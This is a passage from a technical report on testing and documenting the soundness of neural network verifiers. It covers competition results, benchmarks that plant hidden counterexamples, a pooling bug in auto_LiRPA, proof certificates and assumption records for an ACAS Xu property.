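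The only warning sign in the results was Marabou's unusually high success rate. The same benchmark produced a similar pattern in 2026. Ladner and colleagues credit ACT with proving all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, 111 for vibecheck and 70 for PyRAT. Again nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but a bug could also produce these scores. Running it on transformers with known counterexamples would be more informative.

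Comparing verifiers' answers also works badly when the verifiers share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so an error in the library can make all three return the same false "unsat". Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between tools such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT.

### Logical formulas encoded as networks

Test developers can avoid relying on other tools by building problems whose answers they know. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this in SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark made from 100 random logical formulas. Half are satisfiable, meaning some choice of true and false values makes the formula true, and half are not.

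Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all be true. The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Ladner and colleagues give the network's size and the query but not the weights. The following construction fits their description:

1. The example clause is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. One neuron, ReLU(c − a − b), equals 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones.
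2. The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. For each input x, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The output y2 adds these values up.

The query is for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, which exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This equivalence would fail without the condition on y2. For example, a formula that contains all eight possible clauses over three variables can't be satisfied, yet setting every input to 0.5 gives y1 = 1. The condition on y2 excludes that input because it gives y2 = 1.5.

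The satisfiable formulas in SAT ReLU catch false "unsat" answers, and the unsatisfiable ones catch false "sat" answers. The ten false certificates from the software verifier PeSCo all came from similar networks. But SAT ReLU contains only fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so it can't reveal a faulty rule for pooling or Softmax.

It has another weakness as a test of soundness. Most verifiers search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. In 2026, NNV and n2v found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas and proved none of the other 50 properties, so their proof code never ran on a case where it could have issued a false certificate.

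### Training a network to hide its counterexamples

SoundnessBench addresses this problem with counterexamples that the usual searches miss. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with 10 to 75 inputs each. For each network, they made 20 random input points with random labels and surrounded each point with a box of permitted changes. They planted a counterexample in only ten of the 20 boxes, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

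Each coordinate of a planted counterexample differs from the original point's by 98 to 100 per cent of the permitted distance ε, so the counterexample lies near a corner of the box. Training then has two conflicting goals, which are to make the network misclassify the planted point and to make it correctly classify every point that a search is likely to test.

The researchers aim for the wrong class to lead by only 0.01 at the planted point. A larger lead would affect more of the surrounding inputs and make the counterexample easier to find. In tests on four settings, at most 1.2 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden on average without this limit, compared with between 5.8 and 10 with it.

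For the rest of the box, they use adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for misclassified inputs and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Training only on the latest inputs from the search undid earlier progress, so each step also uses inputs found in up to 300 recent rounds. Without these earlier inputs, no counterexample in the four settings stayed hidden.

After training, Zhou and colleagues searched again for counterexamples with much stronger attacks. One attack started from 1,000 random points and took 5,000 steps from each. They discarded every property for which an attack succeeded, leaving 206 with hidden counterexamples. In two networks they examined more closely, the nearest correctly classified input was on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from the counterexample.

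### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

The researchers tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, allowing 100 seconds per property. The table shows every network on which a tool issued false certificates. The counts are calculated from the percentages Zhou and colleagues report. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the number before the slash is for splitting on neurons and the number after is for splitting on inputs.

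| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, three channels | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, one channel | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, three channels | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, one channel | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, three channels | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

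α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because of the same error in auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each window of an image with its mean. One setting gives the size of the window, and another, the stride, gives the distance between one window and the next. The library assumed that the two were equal and, without any warning, computed unsound bounds when they weren't.

A one-dimensional example shows how this assumption can cause a false certificate. Suppose the window size is 2, the stride is 1 and the inputs x1, x2 and x3 lie between 0 and 1. The two means are a = (x1 + x2)/2 and b = (x2 + x3)/2, and a + b reaches 2 when all the inputs are 1. A rule that assumes a stride of 2 starts the second window at x3. If it fills the missing place with zero, it computes a + b = (x1 + x2 + x3)/2, which is at most 1.5. The verifier then certifies the false claim that a + b is at most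 1.6.

Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, who fixed the error, and the corrected version went into both verifiers. Marabou's developers suspect that its failures come from its interaction with the part of Gurobi that solves quadratic problems, but nobody has found the specific cause. The 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates on the Tanh networks, but it can't process the transformers, so the test doesn't show whether the fault is gone.

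Testing a verifier on only one network can miss a bug. Another average-pooling network, with ε = 0.5 and three channels, had ten properties with hidden counterexamples. Neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT certified any of them, although both verifiers still contained the faulty rule.

### How large a bug has to be

Zhou and colleagues deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran the altered tools on four convolutional networks to measure what the benchmark can detect.

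One bug shrank the input set and all the intermediate bounds towards the values for the original point. Shrinking by 25 per cent, for example, turns [−1, 1] into [−0.75, 0.75] if the original value is 0. The planted counterexamples lie within 2 per cent of the limits, so shrinking by 3 per cent removes them from the input set. Yet neither tool issued a false certificate until the bounds had shrunk by at least 26 per cent, and on one network it took about 50 per cent. Smaller amounts of shrinking probably went undetected because the bounds were still too loose to prove anything.

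The other bug discarded some of the new pieces in each round of branch and bound. It went unnoticed until the tools lost between 38 and 45 per cent of them. If every piece splits in two and the tool loses a tenth of the new pieces, the number of pieces still grows 1.8-fold each round. The run then ends in a timeout, which hides the error. The queue empties only when the tool discards or proves about half of the new pieces.

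A clean result on SoundnessBench is therefore weak evidence against small errors. It is also weak evidence about a tool that finds the counterexamples. The version in the 2026 competition had 60 new problems on two networks. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the problems, and vibecheck found them for 39. Ladner and colleagues list the α,β-CROWN team as the benchmark's proposer, so it wasn't a blind test for that tool. Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks whenever verifiers adopt stronger attacks.

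### Comparing bounds with sampled outputs

ACT's comparison of sampled outputs with computed bounds can expose an error even when the final answer is "unknown" or happens to be right.

Testing random inputs works well for finding errors in single operators. On [−2, 0], the endpoint rule gives SiLU a lower bound of −0.238. The function is below that bound on about 63 per cent of the interval, so a handful of random inputs will almost certainly expose the error. A lower bound of −0.278, which is only slightly too high, fails on about 6.5 per cent of the interval, and a test with 100 random inputs would miss the error about once in 800 runs.

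Random samples are much less effective deeper in a network. Suppose a neuron adds 100 inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. Its true range is [−100, 100], but the sum of 100 random inputs usually lies between −12 and 12. If a bug makes the verifier report the range as [−50, 50], random sampling will practically never reveal it, but setting every input to 1 will, because the sum is then 100. A good consistency check should therefore draw random inputs and also search for inputs that push each neuron towards its limits.

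After a test exposes a false certificate, the developer still has to find the cause, which is difficult in a network with thousands of neurons. DelBugV, a tool published in 2023, automates part of this work. According to Zhou and colleagues, it shrinks the network until only the smallest piecewise linear structure that still triggers the bug remains. It uses a general technique called delta debugging, which removes part of the failing case, tests whether the failure still occurs, and keeps the smaller version if it does.

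When a verifier has wrongly reported that a property holds, each test of a smaller network needs two checks. The verifier must still report that the property holds, and some permitted input must still violate it. Without the second check, the program could remove the violation and end up with a network for which the verdict is correct. DelBugV needs a failing case to start from, so it can't find the first one.

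### Checking a reported counterexample

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the competition organisers' check of reported counterexamples depended on the computer that ran it. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently.

The organisers therefore calculated results both with an exact check and with a tolerance of 10^−6. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the choice affected only fifth and sixth place in the ranking. NNV was fifth under the exact rule and nnenum was fifth with the tolerance. The choice had a much larger effect on the number of answers counted as wrong, which rose from 62 to 495 across all tools.

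A tolerance can penalise a correct verifier because it changes the property being checked. Suppose a network computes y = 1000x for x between 0 and 0.001, and the property is "y is at most 1.0005". This holds because y never exceeds 1. If the organisers accept inputs up to 10^−6 outside the permitted range, x = 0.001001 becomes a counterexample with y = 1.001. A verifier that proved the original property would then lose points for a correct proof. No tolerance is small enough to be safe for every network, because a steeper network magnifies it more.

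For 2026, the organisers separated errors in the input from errors in the output. They run every reported input on a CPU with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, and classify it as follows.

| Reported input | Output in ONNX Runtime | Tool that reported "violated" | Tools that answered "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted set | Violates the property exactly | Full points | Penalty |
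| Inside the permitted set | Misses a violation by at most 10^−4 | Full points | No penalty |
| Inside the permitted set | Misses by more than 10^−4 | Penalty | No penalty |
| Outside the permitted set | Any | Penalty | No penalty |

The different treatment makes sense because a tool chooses the input and can check it against the limits, while the output depends on how ONNX Runtime rounds, which the tool can't control.

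Rounding can still make a tool's counterexample break the exact input rule. If the upper limit is 0.1, the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, so a counterexample placed at the limit and stored in 32 bits is slightly outside the set. The tool should move the input to the next smaller 32-bit number and rerun the network before it reports a violation.

Two tools can still both earn points for contradictory answers in 2026. If the worst margin on the input set is 0.00005, the property holds, but a tool that reports the worst input as a violation gets full credit. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference also computes with limited precision, so it can't settle the closest cases for every implementation. Users can settle most of these cases for the exact network by evaluating it at the reported input with outward rounding, which takes little time for a single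 point. If the whole output interval violates the property, the counterexample is genuine.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The table lists incorrect answers in the main track, including the previous year's figures under both rules.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, tolerance of 10^−6 | 2026 | Where the 2026 errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 on safeNLP |
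| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | – | – | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 | Image generation (cGAN) |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 | |
| vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 | |

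These totals don't measure soundness, because they combine false "unsat" answers with invalid or missing counterexamples. The results for each benchmark sometimes help to separate these errors. ACAS Xu has 47 violated properties and 139 that hold. ACT found valid counterexamples for 46 of the 47, so at most one of its three errors can be a false "unsat", and the others must be invalid reports of violations. On the distribution-shift benchmark, ACT correctly identified one of the eight violated properties and gave seven wrong answers. Those seven are probably the other violated properties, but the totals don't show whether ACT missed the violations or reported them with bad counterexamples.

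NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP may come more from the new rules than from new bugs. The 2025 and 2026 competition reports list the same version of its code. Its 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 errors add up to 659, just below the 662 violations that the best tools found. Most of the errors are therefore probably violations that NeuralSAT found but reported with inputs that failed the stricter check. Publishing separate totals for false "unsat" answers and rejected counterexamples would settle such questions.

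A low total doesn't show that a tool is sound either. On the image-generation benchmark, the organisers accepted nine "unsat" answers from SobolBox, a tool that doesn't prove anything, and at most eight from any other tool.

### A verifier written with an AI coding assistant

The new verifier vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, came second in both tracks. They created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several established methods, including zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It scored 2,278.6 in the main track, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, which has been in development for years.

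vibecheck's 3,108 accepted answers in the main track included 1,947 "unsat" verdicts, and the organisers recorded no errors. It solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly. On SoundnessBench it found 39 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and scored higher than α,β-CROWN, which found more counterexamples but gave one wrong answer.

Comparing vibecheck with other tools provides some further reassurance. It did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark, so it had none of the unexplained success that Marabou had in 2023. On several benchmarks, including safeNLP with its 418 proofs, vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both settled every problem without a recorded error, so they must have agreed on every verdict.

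This is good evidence that vibecheck is not grossly unsound, but weaker evidence that it handles unusual operators or small rounding errors correctly. vibecheck also uses a version of α-CROWN's method for tightening ReLU bounds, so the two tools could share a mistake in the underlying mathematics. Because a coding assistant can write code faster than people can review it, users of a tool written by one would especially benefit from a way to check its proofs that doesn't depend on how the code was written.

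### Proof certificates

A proof-producing verifier records why each piece of the problem contains no counterexample, so that a simpler program can check the reasoning. Isac and colleagues added this to Marabou in 2022. For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, a proof of "y is at most 1.5" rules out y > 1.5 in two cases:

1. If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Together with x ≤ 1, this gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5.
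2. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x. Together with x ≥ −1, this also gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5.

For each case, the certificate lists the constraints to combine and a multiplier for each, here always 1 or −1. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the variables cancel and leave a false statement. It also confirms that the two cases cover every input. If the verifier had lost the case x ≤ 0 from its queue, the certificate would be incomplete and the checker would reject it. In larger problems, the verifier also derives new bounds, and the certificate must justify each new bound that the proof uses.

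A checker of this kind would catch many of the errors described earlier, such as a solver running out of time or reporting "infeasible" because of rounding. But its own arithmetic has to be safe. Marabou's original proof checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They proved properties of the new checker, as well as the Farkas lemma it relies on. Tobler and colleagues instead proved the certifier itself correct. With a verified checker, developers can freely change the verifier, because a bug there can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects.

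The extra time and storage needed depend on the size of the proof. Isac and colleagues reported that Marabou produced proofs in almost all of their ACAS Xu tests with little extra time, but those networks have only 300 neurons. If a larger run ends with a million pieces and stores 10,000 multipliers of 8 bytes for each, the certificate takes up 80 gigabytes, although many multipliers are zero and needn't be stored. The proof minimisation method of Isac, Refaeli and colleagues reduces the size by removing derived facts that the final proof doesn't need, but this adds time to verification.

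Proofs also still depend on particular tools and methods. Zhou and colleagues point out that the 2022 method can't test most independently developed verifiers. NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own work on generating and checking proofs, which Ladner and colleagues cite. Marabou's original proof method handles piecewise linear networks, so it couldn't have covered the vision transformers on which Marabou failed in 2023, because those networks multiply computed values together and use Softmax.

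Many fast verifiers rely on abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse. Certifying such a result takes two proofs. The first shows that the smaller network satisfies the property, and an existing proof-producing verifier can generate it. The second shows that if the smaller network satisfies the property, the original network does too. For example, if the first proof shows that the smaller network's output z is at most 1.4, then proving that the original network's output y is at most 1.5 also requires a proof that y never exceeds z by more than 0.1 on the input set.

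A correct proof checked by a correct program still covers only the constraints that the checker receives. If the verifier interprets an opset 11 Softmax using the opset 13 rule and passes on the resulting constraints, the checker will accept a valid proof about the wrong network. To catch this, the checker has to build the constraints from the model file and the query with its own parser, preferably one written by different people. Users must then trust that parser, along with the checker's compiler and the code that prints its verdict. A proof in exact arithmetic establishes theoretical soundness but not deployment soundness.

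## How to write the assumptions down

A proof checker can confirm the reasoning behind a "holds" verdict, but it can't confirm which network an engineer meant to verify, what units the inputs had or which computer will run the network. Someone has to write these down in an assumption record, which lists the conditions under which the verdict is valid. A reader can then compare the record with the system in use, even years later.

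### What the record should contain

The record first has to tie the property to a model, because a VNN-LIB query doesn't name a model file. The user pairs the two in the command that starts the verifier. A query written for one network also passes the type checker with any other network whose inputs and outputs have the same types and shapes. The 45 ACAS Xu networks all have five inputs and five outputs, so if nobody saves the command, the query won't show which of them the verifier analysed. Including a hash of the model file in the record solves this, because a hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one weight changes it.

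Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes leave out even the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions. The table lists what a reader needs to judge a verdict. "Program" means that the verifier can fill in or check the entry automatically.

| Item | What to write down | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash, ONNX version, opset | Program |
| Property | Hash, VNN-LIB version, declared number type | Program |
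| Meaning of the property | One plain sentence, including how the system interprets the outputs | User |
| Inputs | Ranges in physical units and every conversion before the network | User |
| Operators | Each operator in the file, its bound rule or relaxation, any custom code | Program, but nobody can prove agreement with ONNX |
| Verifier's arithmetic | Processor, precision, rounding method, solver tolerances | Program |
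| Deployment arithmetic | Processor, precision, library, order of operations | User |
| Trusted components | Versions of the verifier, parsers, solver and libraries | Program, for the versions only |
| Verdict | Whether "holds" rests on a proof, a search or a probability | Program |
| Known limits | Known bugs, parts of the system outside the proof | Developer and user |

Nobody can yet prove that a verifier's operators match ONNX's, because ONNX has no formal semantics. The record can still include weaker evidence, such as the number of random inputs on which the outputs of the verifier's imported network matched those of ONNX Runtime.

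Often nobody can check whether the input set covers the inputs that will occur in practice, either. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that for most networks the set of realistic inputs has no precise mathematical definition. Specifications usually approximate it with small regions around the training examples. A certificate for 1,000 such regions covers only those regions, and the next photograph from a camera may fall outside all of them.

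### A record for an ACAS Xu property

Property 3 of ACAS Xu forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. Ladner and colleagues write that each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and that the system picks the advisory with the lowest output. The selection rule is easy to get wrong because classifiers usually pick the highest output.

Suppose a faulty network always gives "clear of conflict" a score of 0.1 and every other advisory 0.5. Because the lowest score wins, the system always advises "clear of conflict", which violates the property. A user who thinks the highest score wins will ask the verifier for an input on which "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as the others. No such input exists, so the verifier correctly returns "unsat" for a query that doesn't test the property.

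The record below is for an imaginary run of PyRAT on a CPU. The hashes, the opset, the comparison with ONNX Runtime and the verdict are invented, but the input ranges come from the benchmark's definition.

| Item | Entry | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ACAS Xu network 1_1, hash 7c41e0…, opset 11 | Program |
| Property | Property 3, hash b29d53…, VNN-LIB 2.0, number type "real" | Program |
| Meaning | "Clear of conflict" never has the lowest score; a tie for lowest counts as a violation | User |
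| Input set | Distance 1,500 to 1,800 feet; intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead; relative heading at least 3.10 radians; own speed at least 980 and intruder's at least 960 feet per second | User |
| Conversion | Done before the network. For distance: subtract 19,791 feet, divide by 60,261 feet, giving about −0.3035 to −0.2986 | User |
| Operators | Matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU; zonotope relaxation for ReLU, splits on the inputs; no custom rules | Program |
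| Agreement with ONNX | Same outputs as ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 to within 0.00001 on 1,000 random permitted inputs | Nobody can prove it |
| Verifier's arithmetic | CPU only; the developers claim floating-point soundness there | Program, for the processor |
| Deployment arithmetic | No claim; the onboard computer is not yet known | User |
| Trusted components | PyRAT commit 2dc848d (closed source), its parsers, Python | Program, for the versions |
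| Verdict | "Holds", from a proof over the whole input set; no proof certificate | Program |
| Limits | Covers one of 45 networks, and neither the sensors nor the code that selects a network | User |

The conversion entry guards against a mistake that can't be detected from either file. If the user entered 1,500 to 1,800 into the query without converting them, the verifier would treat them as already converted. They would then correspond to an intruder at least 90 million feet (about 27,500 kilometres) away, so the resulting proof could be correct but irrelevant to collisions.

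The deployment entry limits how an engineer can use the verdict. This run supports the claim that the exact network satisfies property 3, but the engineer can't extend that claim to the unit in the aircraft until someone specifies the unit's arithmetic and accounts for its rounding.

PyRAT settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition, with 116 seconds for each, but it ran on a machine with a graphics processor, so those results couldn't replace this run.

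### What developers currently state

The developers' own descriptions in Ladner and colleagues all date from the 2026 competition, so four tools can be compared directly. Marabou did not enter that year.

| Item | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Competition repository, no commit | Commit 2dc848d | Commit 376568b | Commit 798551a |
| Networks and operators | Convolutional, recurrent, Transformers; ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions, pooling | Convolutional, recurrent, transformers; ReLU, sigmoid, Softmax, Floor | Feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent, graph networks, neural differential equations | No list |
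| Method | Linear bounds, branch and bound | Zonotopes, branch and bound | Star sets, zonotopes, conformal prediction | Zonotopes, input and neuron splitting |
| Verifier's arithmetic | 32-bit or 64-bit; no claim about rounding | Floating-point soundness on CPU | Not stated | Not stated |
| Processor | CPU and GPU | CPU and GPU | CPU; GPU only for conformal prediction | GPU |
| Outside software | Gurobi for some benchmarks | None listed | MATLAB | MATLAB |
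| Stated limits on "holds" | None | No soundness claim for GPU | Only a probability with conformal prediction | None |
| Deployment arithmetic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These descriptions are short, and the tools' manuals may contain more. The descriptions still help show what readers can learn only from a record of the individual run. For example, α,β-CROWN works in either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so readers can't tell from its description which precision produced a particular proof.

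In NNV's entry, only the probabilistic method uses the graphics processor. If the tool recorded which processor it used for each "unsat", readers could tell its proofs from its probabilistic answers, and the competition format wouldn't need a new verdict.

Ladner and colleagues specify ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 for their counterexample check. Anyone can install these versions, but the processor depends on which of three machine types each team chose, so fixing the software doesn't fully fix the arithmetic.

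### What program analysis learned earlier

The same questions came up years earlier for static analysers, which examine a program's code without running it. A sound analyser accounts for everything the program could do. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that was sound. JavaScript's eval function, for instance, runs a piece of text as code. If an analyser can't determine what the text will be, it may treat eval as doing nothing, because allowing for every possible effect would make the results useless.

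"In Defense of Soundiness: A Manifesto" calls a tool "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but deliberately makes exceptions for a few features that experts know about. The paper accepts such exceptions but criticises papers that mention them only in passing. It says papers should explain what the exceptions mean in general and measure their effect on the programs analysed. A claim of soundness "modulo features X and Y" is of little help if nearly every real program contains X and Y. Similarly, a verifier that is "sound except for Softmax" isn't sound for ordinary transformers. A record of an individual run can be more useful because it can state whether the model contains Softmax.

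Their defence of unsound tools doesn't apply to verifiers. They argue that most users of static analysis can tolerate unsoundness, but their examples are code editors and bug finders, which they explicitly distinguish from program verifiers. A bug finder that misses a bug is still useful for the others it finds, whereas a verifier that misses a counterexample may lead someone to stop looking for one.

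In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz turned such exceptions into conditions that a computer can test. They studied Clousot, a commercial analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform. Wherever Clousot assumes something without checking it, their tool inserts an "assumed" statement into the analysed code.

For example, Clousot ignores integer overflow, so the statement inserted before a = a + 1 requires a + 1 to give the same result as it would with integers of unlimited size. A 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a has that value when the program runs, adding 1 produces −2,147,483,648 and the condition fails, which shows where Clousot's reasoning stopped applying.

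The researchers added these statements to six open-source projects and ran the projects' own tests. Clousot had analysed 33 per cent of the projects' methods without any unsound assumption. The tests violated an assumption in 2 to 26 per cent of the remaining methods. The researchers inspected the methods with violations by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed because of an assumption.

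This is encouraging for a bug finder but weaker evidence for a verifier, because the tests exercised only some of the possible inputs and further violations could exist. Some of the inserted conditions are also too weak. For example, Clousot assumes that certain functions always return the same result, and the inserted check calls the function again and compares the two results. A random function can pass that check by chance.

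Listing the assumptions also took two years of reading publications, testing Clousot and talking to its designers. Even so, Christakis and colleagues don't claim to have formally proved that the list is complete. Verifier developers could avoid much of this work by writing down each assumption when they write the code that depends on it.

### Aviation rules and the ISO standard

Aviation certification already requires some of this documentation. DO-333 (2011), the formal-methods supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, requires applicants to justify that each analysis method is sound. They must also describe and justify all the assumptions behind an analysis, including those about the computer that will run the software. An applicant would therefore have to fill in an empty deployment entry, like the one in the ACAS Xu record, before using the proof for certification.

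DO-330 (2011) covers the qualification of software tools. A tool's user writes operational requirements that define its intended use and environment, and checks that the tool meets them. Qualification applies only to that use, so a verifier qualified for small ReLU networks on a CPU wouldn't automatically be qualified for transformers on a GPU.

In a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the operating conditions for which they designed the system. These conditions correspond to the input entries in the record. EASA also asks applicants to identify the steps that turn a trained model into the deployed one and to validate the assumptions behind those steps. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning.

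ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is an international standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. An assumption record would give an assessor the details needed to follow that process for a particular verdict.

### Will anyone read the list?

A record with dozens of entries can fail because nobody reads it, but most readers don't need every entry. In the ACAS Xu example, a user has to confirm five of the twelve entries, and one more is unproven. A verifier could print these six next to the verdict and put the rest in an attached file.

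Deployed software can also use the record directly. Before loading a network, it can compute the file's hash and stop if the hash differs from the one in the record. During operation, it can check whether the five ACAS Xu measurements are within the verified ranges. This certificate doesn't apply to measurements outside those ranges, though they aren't necessarily dangerous.

### Keeping the record in step with the code

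Written descriptions also stop matching the software over time. The 2026 competition report contains such discrepancies. Its summary table lists no outside licence for vibecheck or Bright, but both tools' descriptions list Gurobi. nnenum's description names GLPK as its linear solver but also lists an optional Gurobi licence, so a reader can't tell which solver produced a given answer. The description of the safeNLP benchmark refers to two networks, but the table of statistics lists one.

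These are small slips in a long document, and none of them shows that a verdict is wrong. But a program would have avoided them by recording the solver it called and the hash of every model it opened.

The verifier should therefore create the record during the run, from the same checks that protect the proof. NeuralVerification.jl, for example, relies on a default m of 1,000 in the mixed-integer encoding of ReLU. Code can test whether m is large enough:

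```
if m < max(abs(low), abs(high)):
    return "error: m is too small for this neuron"
record.add("ReLU encoding", m, low, high)
```

Here low and high are proven limits on the neuron's input. For example, if they are 0 and 2,000 and m is 1,000, the program stops. If the check passes, the program adds an entry containing the values it tested. Because the check and the entry are in the same place, a developer who later changes the encoding is less likely to update one without the other. In Python, an ordinary "if" is safer than an "assert", because Python skips assertions in optimised mode.

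*Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) describes a check in the static analyser Mopsa that neural network verifiers could copy. Mopsa warns the user if analysing an assignment turns a non-empty set of possible program states into an empty one. An assignment can't make every state disappear, so the warning indicates a bug in the analyser. Similarly, no layer of a neural network can turn a non-empty set of inputs into an empty set of outputs, and a verifier can check for this after every layer with little extra computation.

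Assumptions also need to be checked together, because a list of individually reasonable assumptions can still be contradictory. Suppose one engineer requires the distance to the intruder to be at least 1,500, in feet, and another requires it to be at most 549, in metres. Each limit makes sense in its own unit, but if the verifier receives only the numbers, no input can satisfy both limits, and the verifier will prove any property.

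*Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015) describes an automatic check for contradictory assumptions in the software verifier CBMC. After each assumption, the developers of a recovery system for small drones inserted a statement that always fails. If CBMC finds that no execution can reach that statement, the assumptions up to that point rule out every execution, and the user gets a warning. This shows at which assumption the contradiction arises, which a single check at the end would not.

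### Assumptions that nobody can confirm or nobody has noticed

A verifier cannot confirm every condition, so the reader needs to know how much of the result depends on the unconfirmed ones. *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) presents a method that analyses a program once and returns a result for every subset of a list of assumptions.

A small network shows why this would be useful. Suppose it computes y = x1 + x2, where both inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the property is "y is at most 3". Assumption A is that x1 never exceeds 1, and assumption B is that x2 never exceeds 1.

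| Assumptions accepted | Upper bound on y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Violated, for example at (2, 2) |
| A only | 3 | Holds |
| B only | 3 | Holds |
| A and B | 2 | Holds |

A record that listed both assumptions and the verdict "holds" would suggest that the proof needs both. The table shows that either is enough, so a reader who doubts B can still rely on the result if A is true. Ten assumptions have 1,024 subsets, and the computation needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially, so the paper also outlines a faster approximation. The paper's method is for ordinary programs, and adapting it to a large network would be a research project. A verifier could more easily rerun the proof without each doubtful assumption in turn, which takes ten extra runs for ten assumptions.

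Developers can't record an assumption they don't know about. *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (2021) notes that papers and documentation leave out many of the unsound assumptions in security tools. Developers are sometimes unaware of an assumption because they inherited it from earlier research or misunderstood part of Android. The error in auto_LiRPA's average pooling was of this kind. A list of known limits is unlikely to have included "the stride must equal the window size" before SoundnessBench exposed the error.

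Testing is the only remedy for such gaps, and each gap found should lead to a new entry or a correction. The entry has to be precise. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) uses large language model agents to explain why static analysers miss some function calls in a program. An agent receives a missed call and the source code of both the analyser and the analysed program, then suggests which limitation of the analyser is responsible.

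In one example the call depends on reflection, a Java feature that lets a program look up code by name while it runs. The agent identifies the cause as reflection with a name that isn't fixed in the code, rather than reflection in general, and points to the relevant file and lines. For the pooling error, "the stride must equal the window size" is a condition that the importer can test, whereas "average pooling is unsupported" would exclude networks that the library handled correctly.

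An agent's explanation is a suggestion that someone has to confirm. To confirm an explanation of a verifier's error, a developer can build a small network that meets the suspected condition and has a known counterexample. If the verifier reports "holds", the developer has reproduced the error and can make the importer refuse networks that meet the condition until someone corrects the rule.
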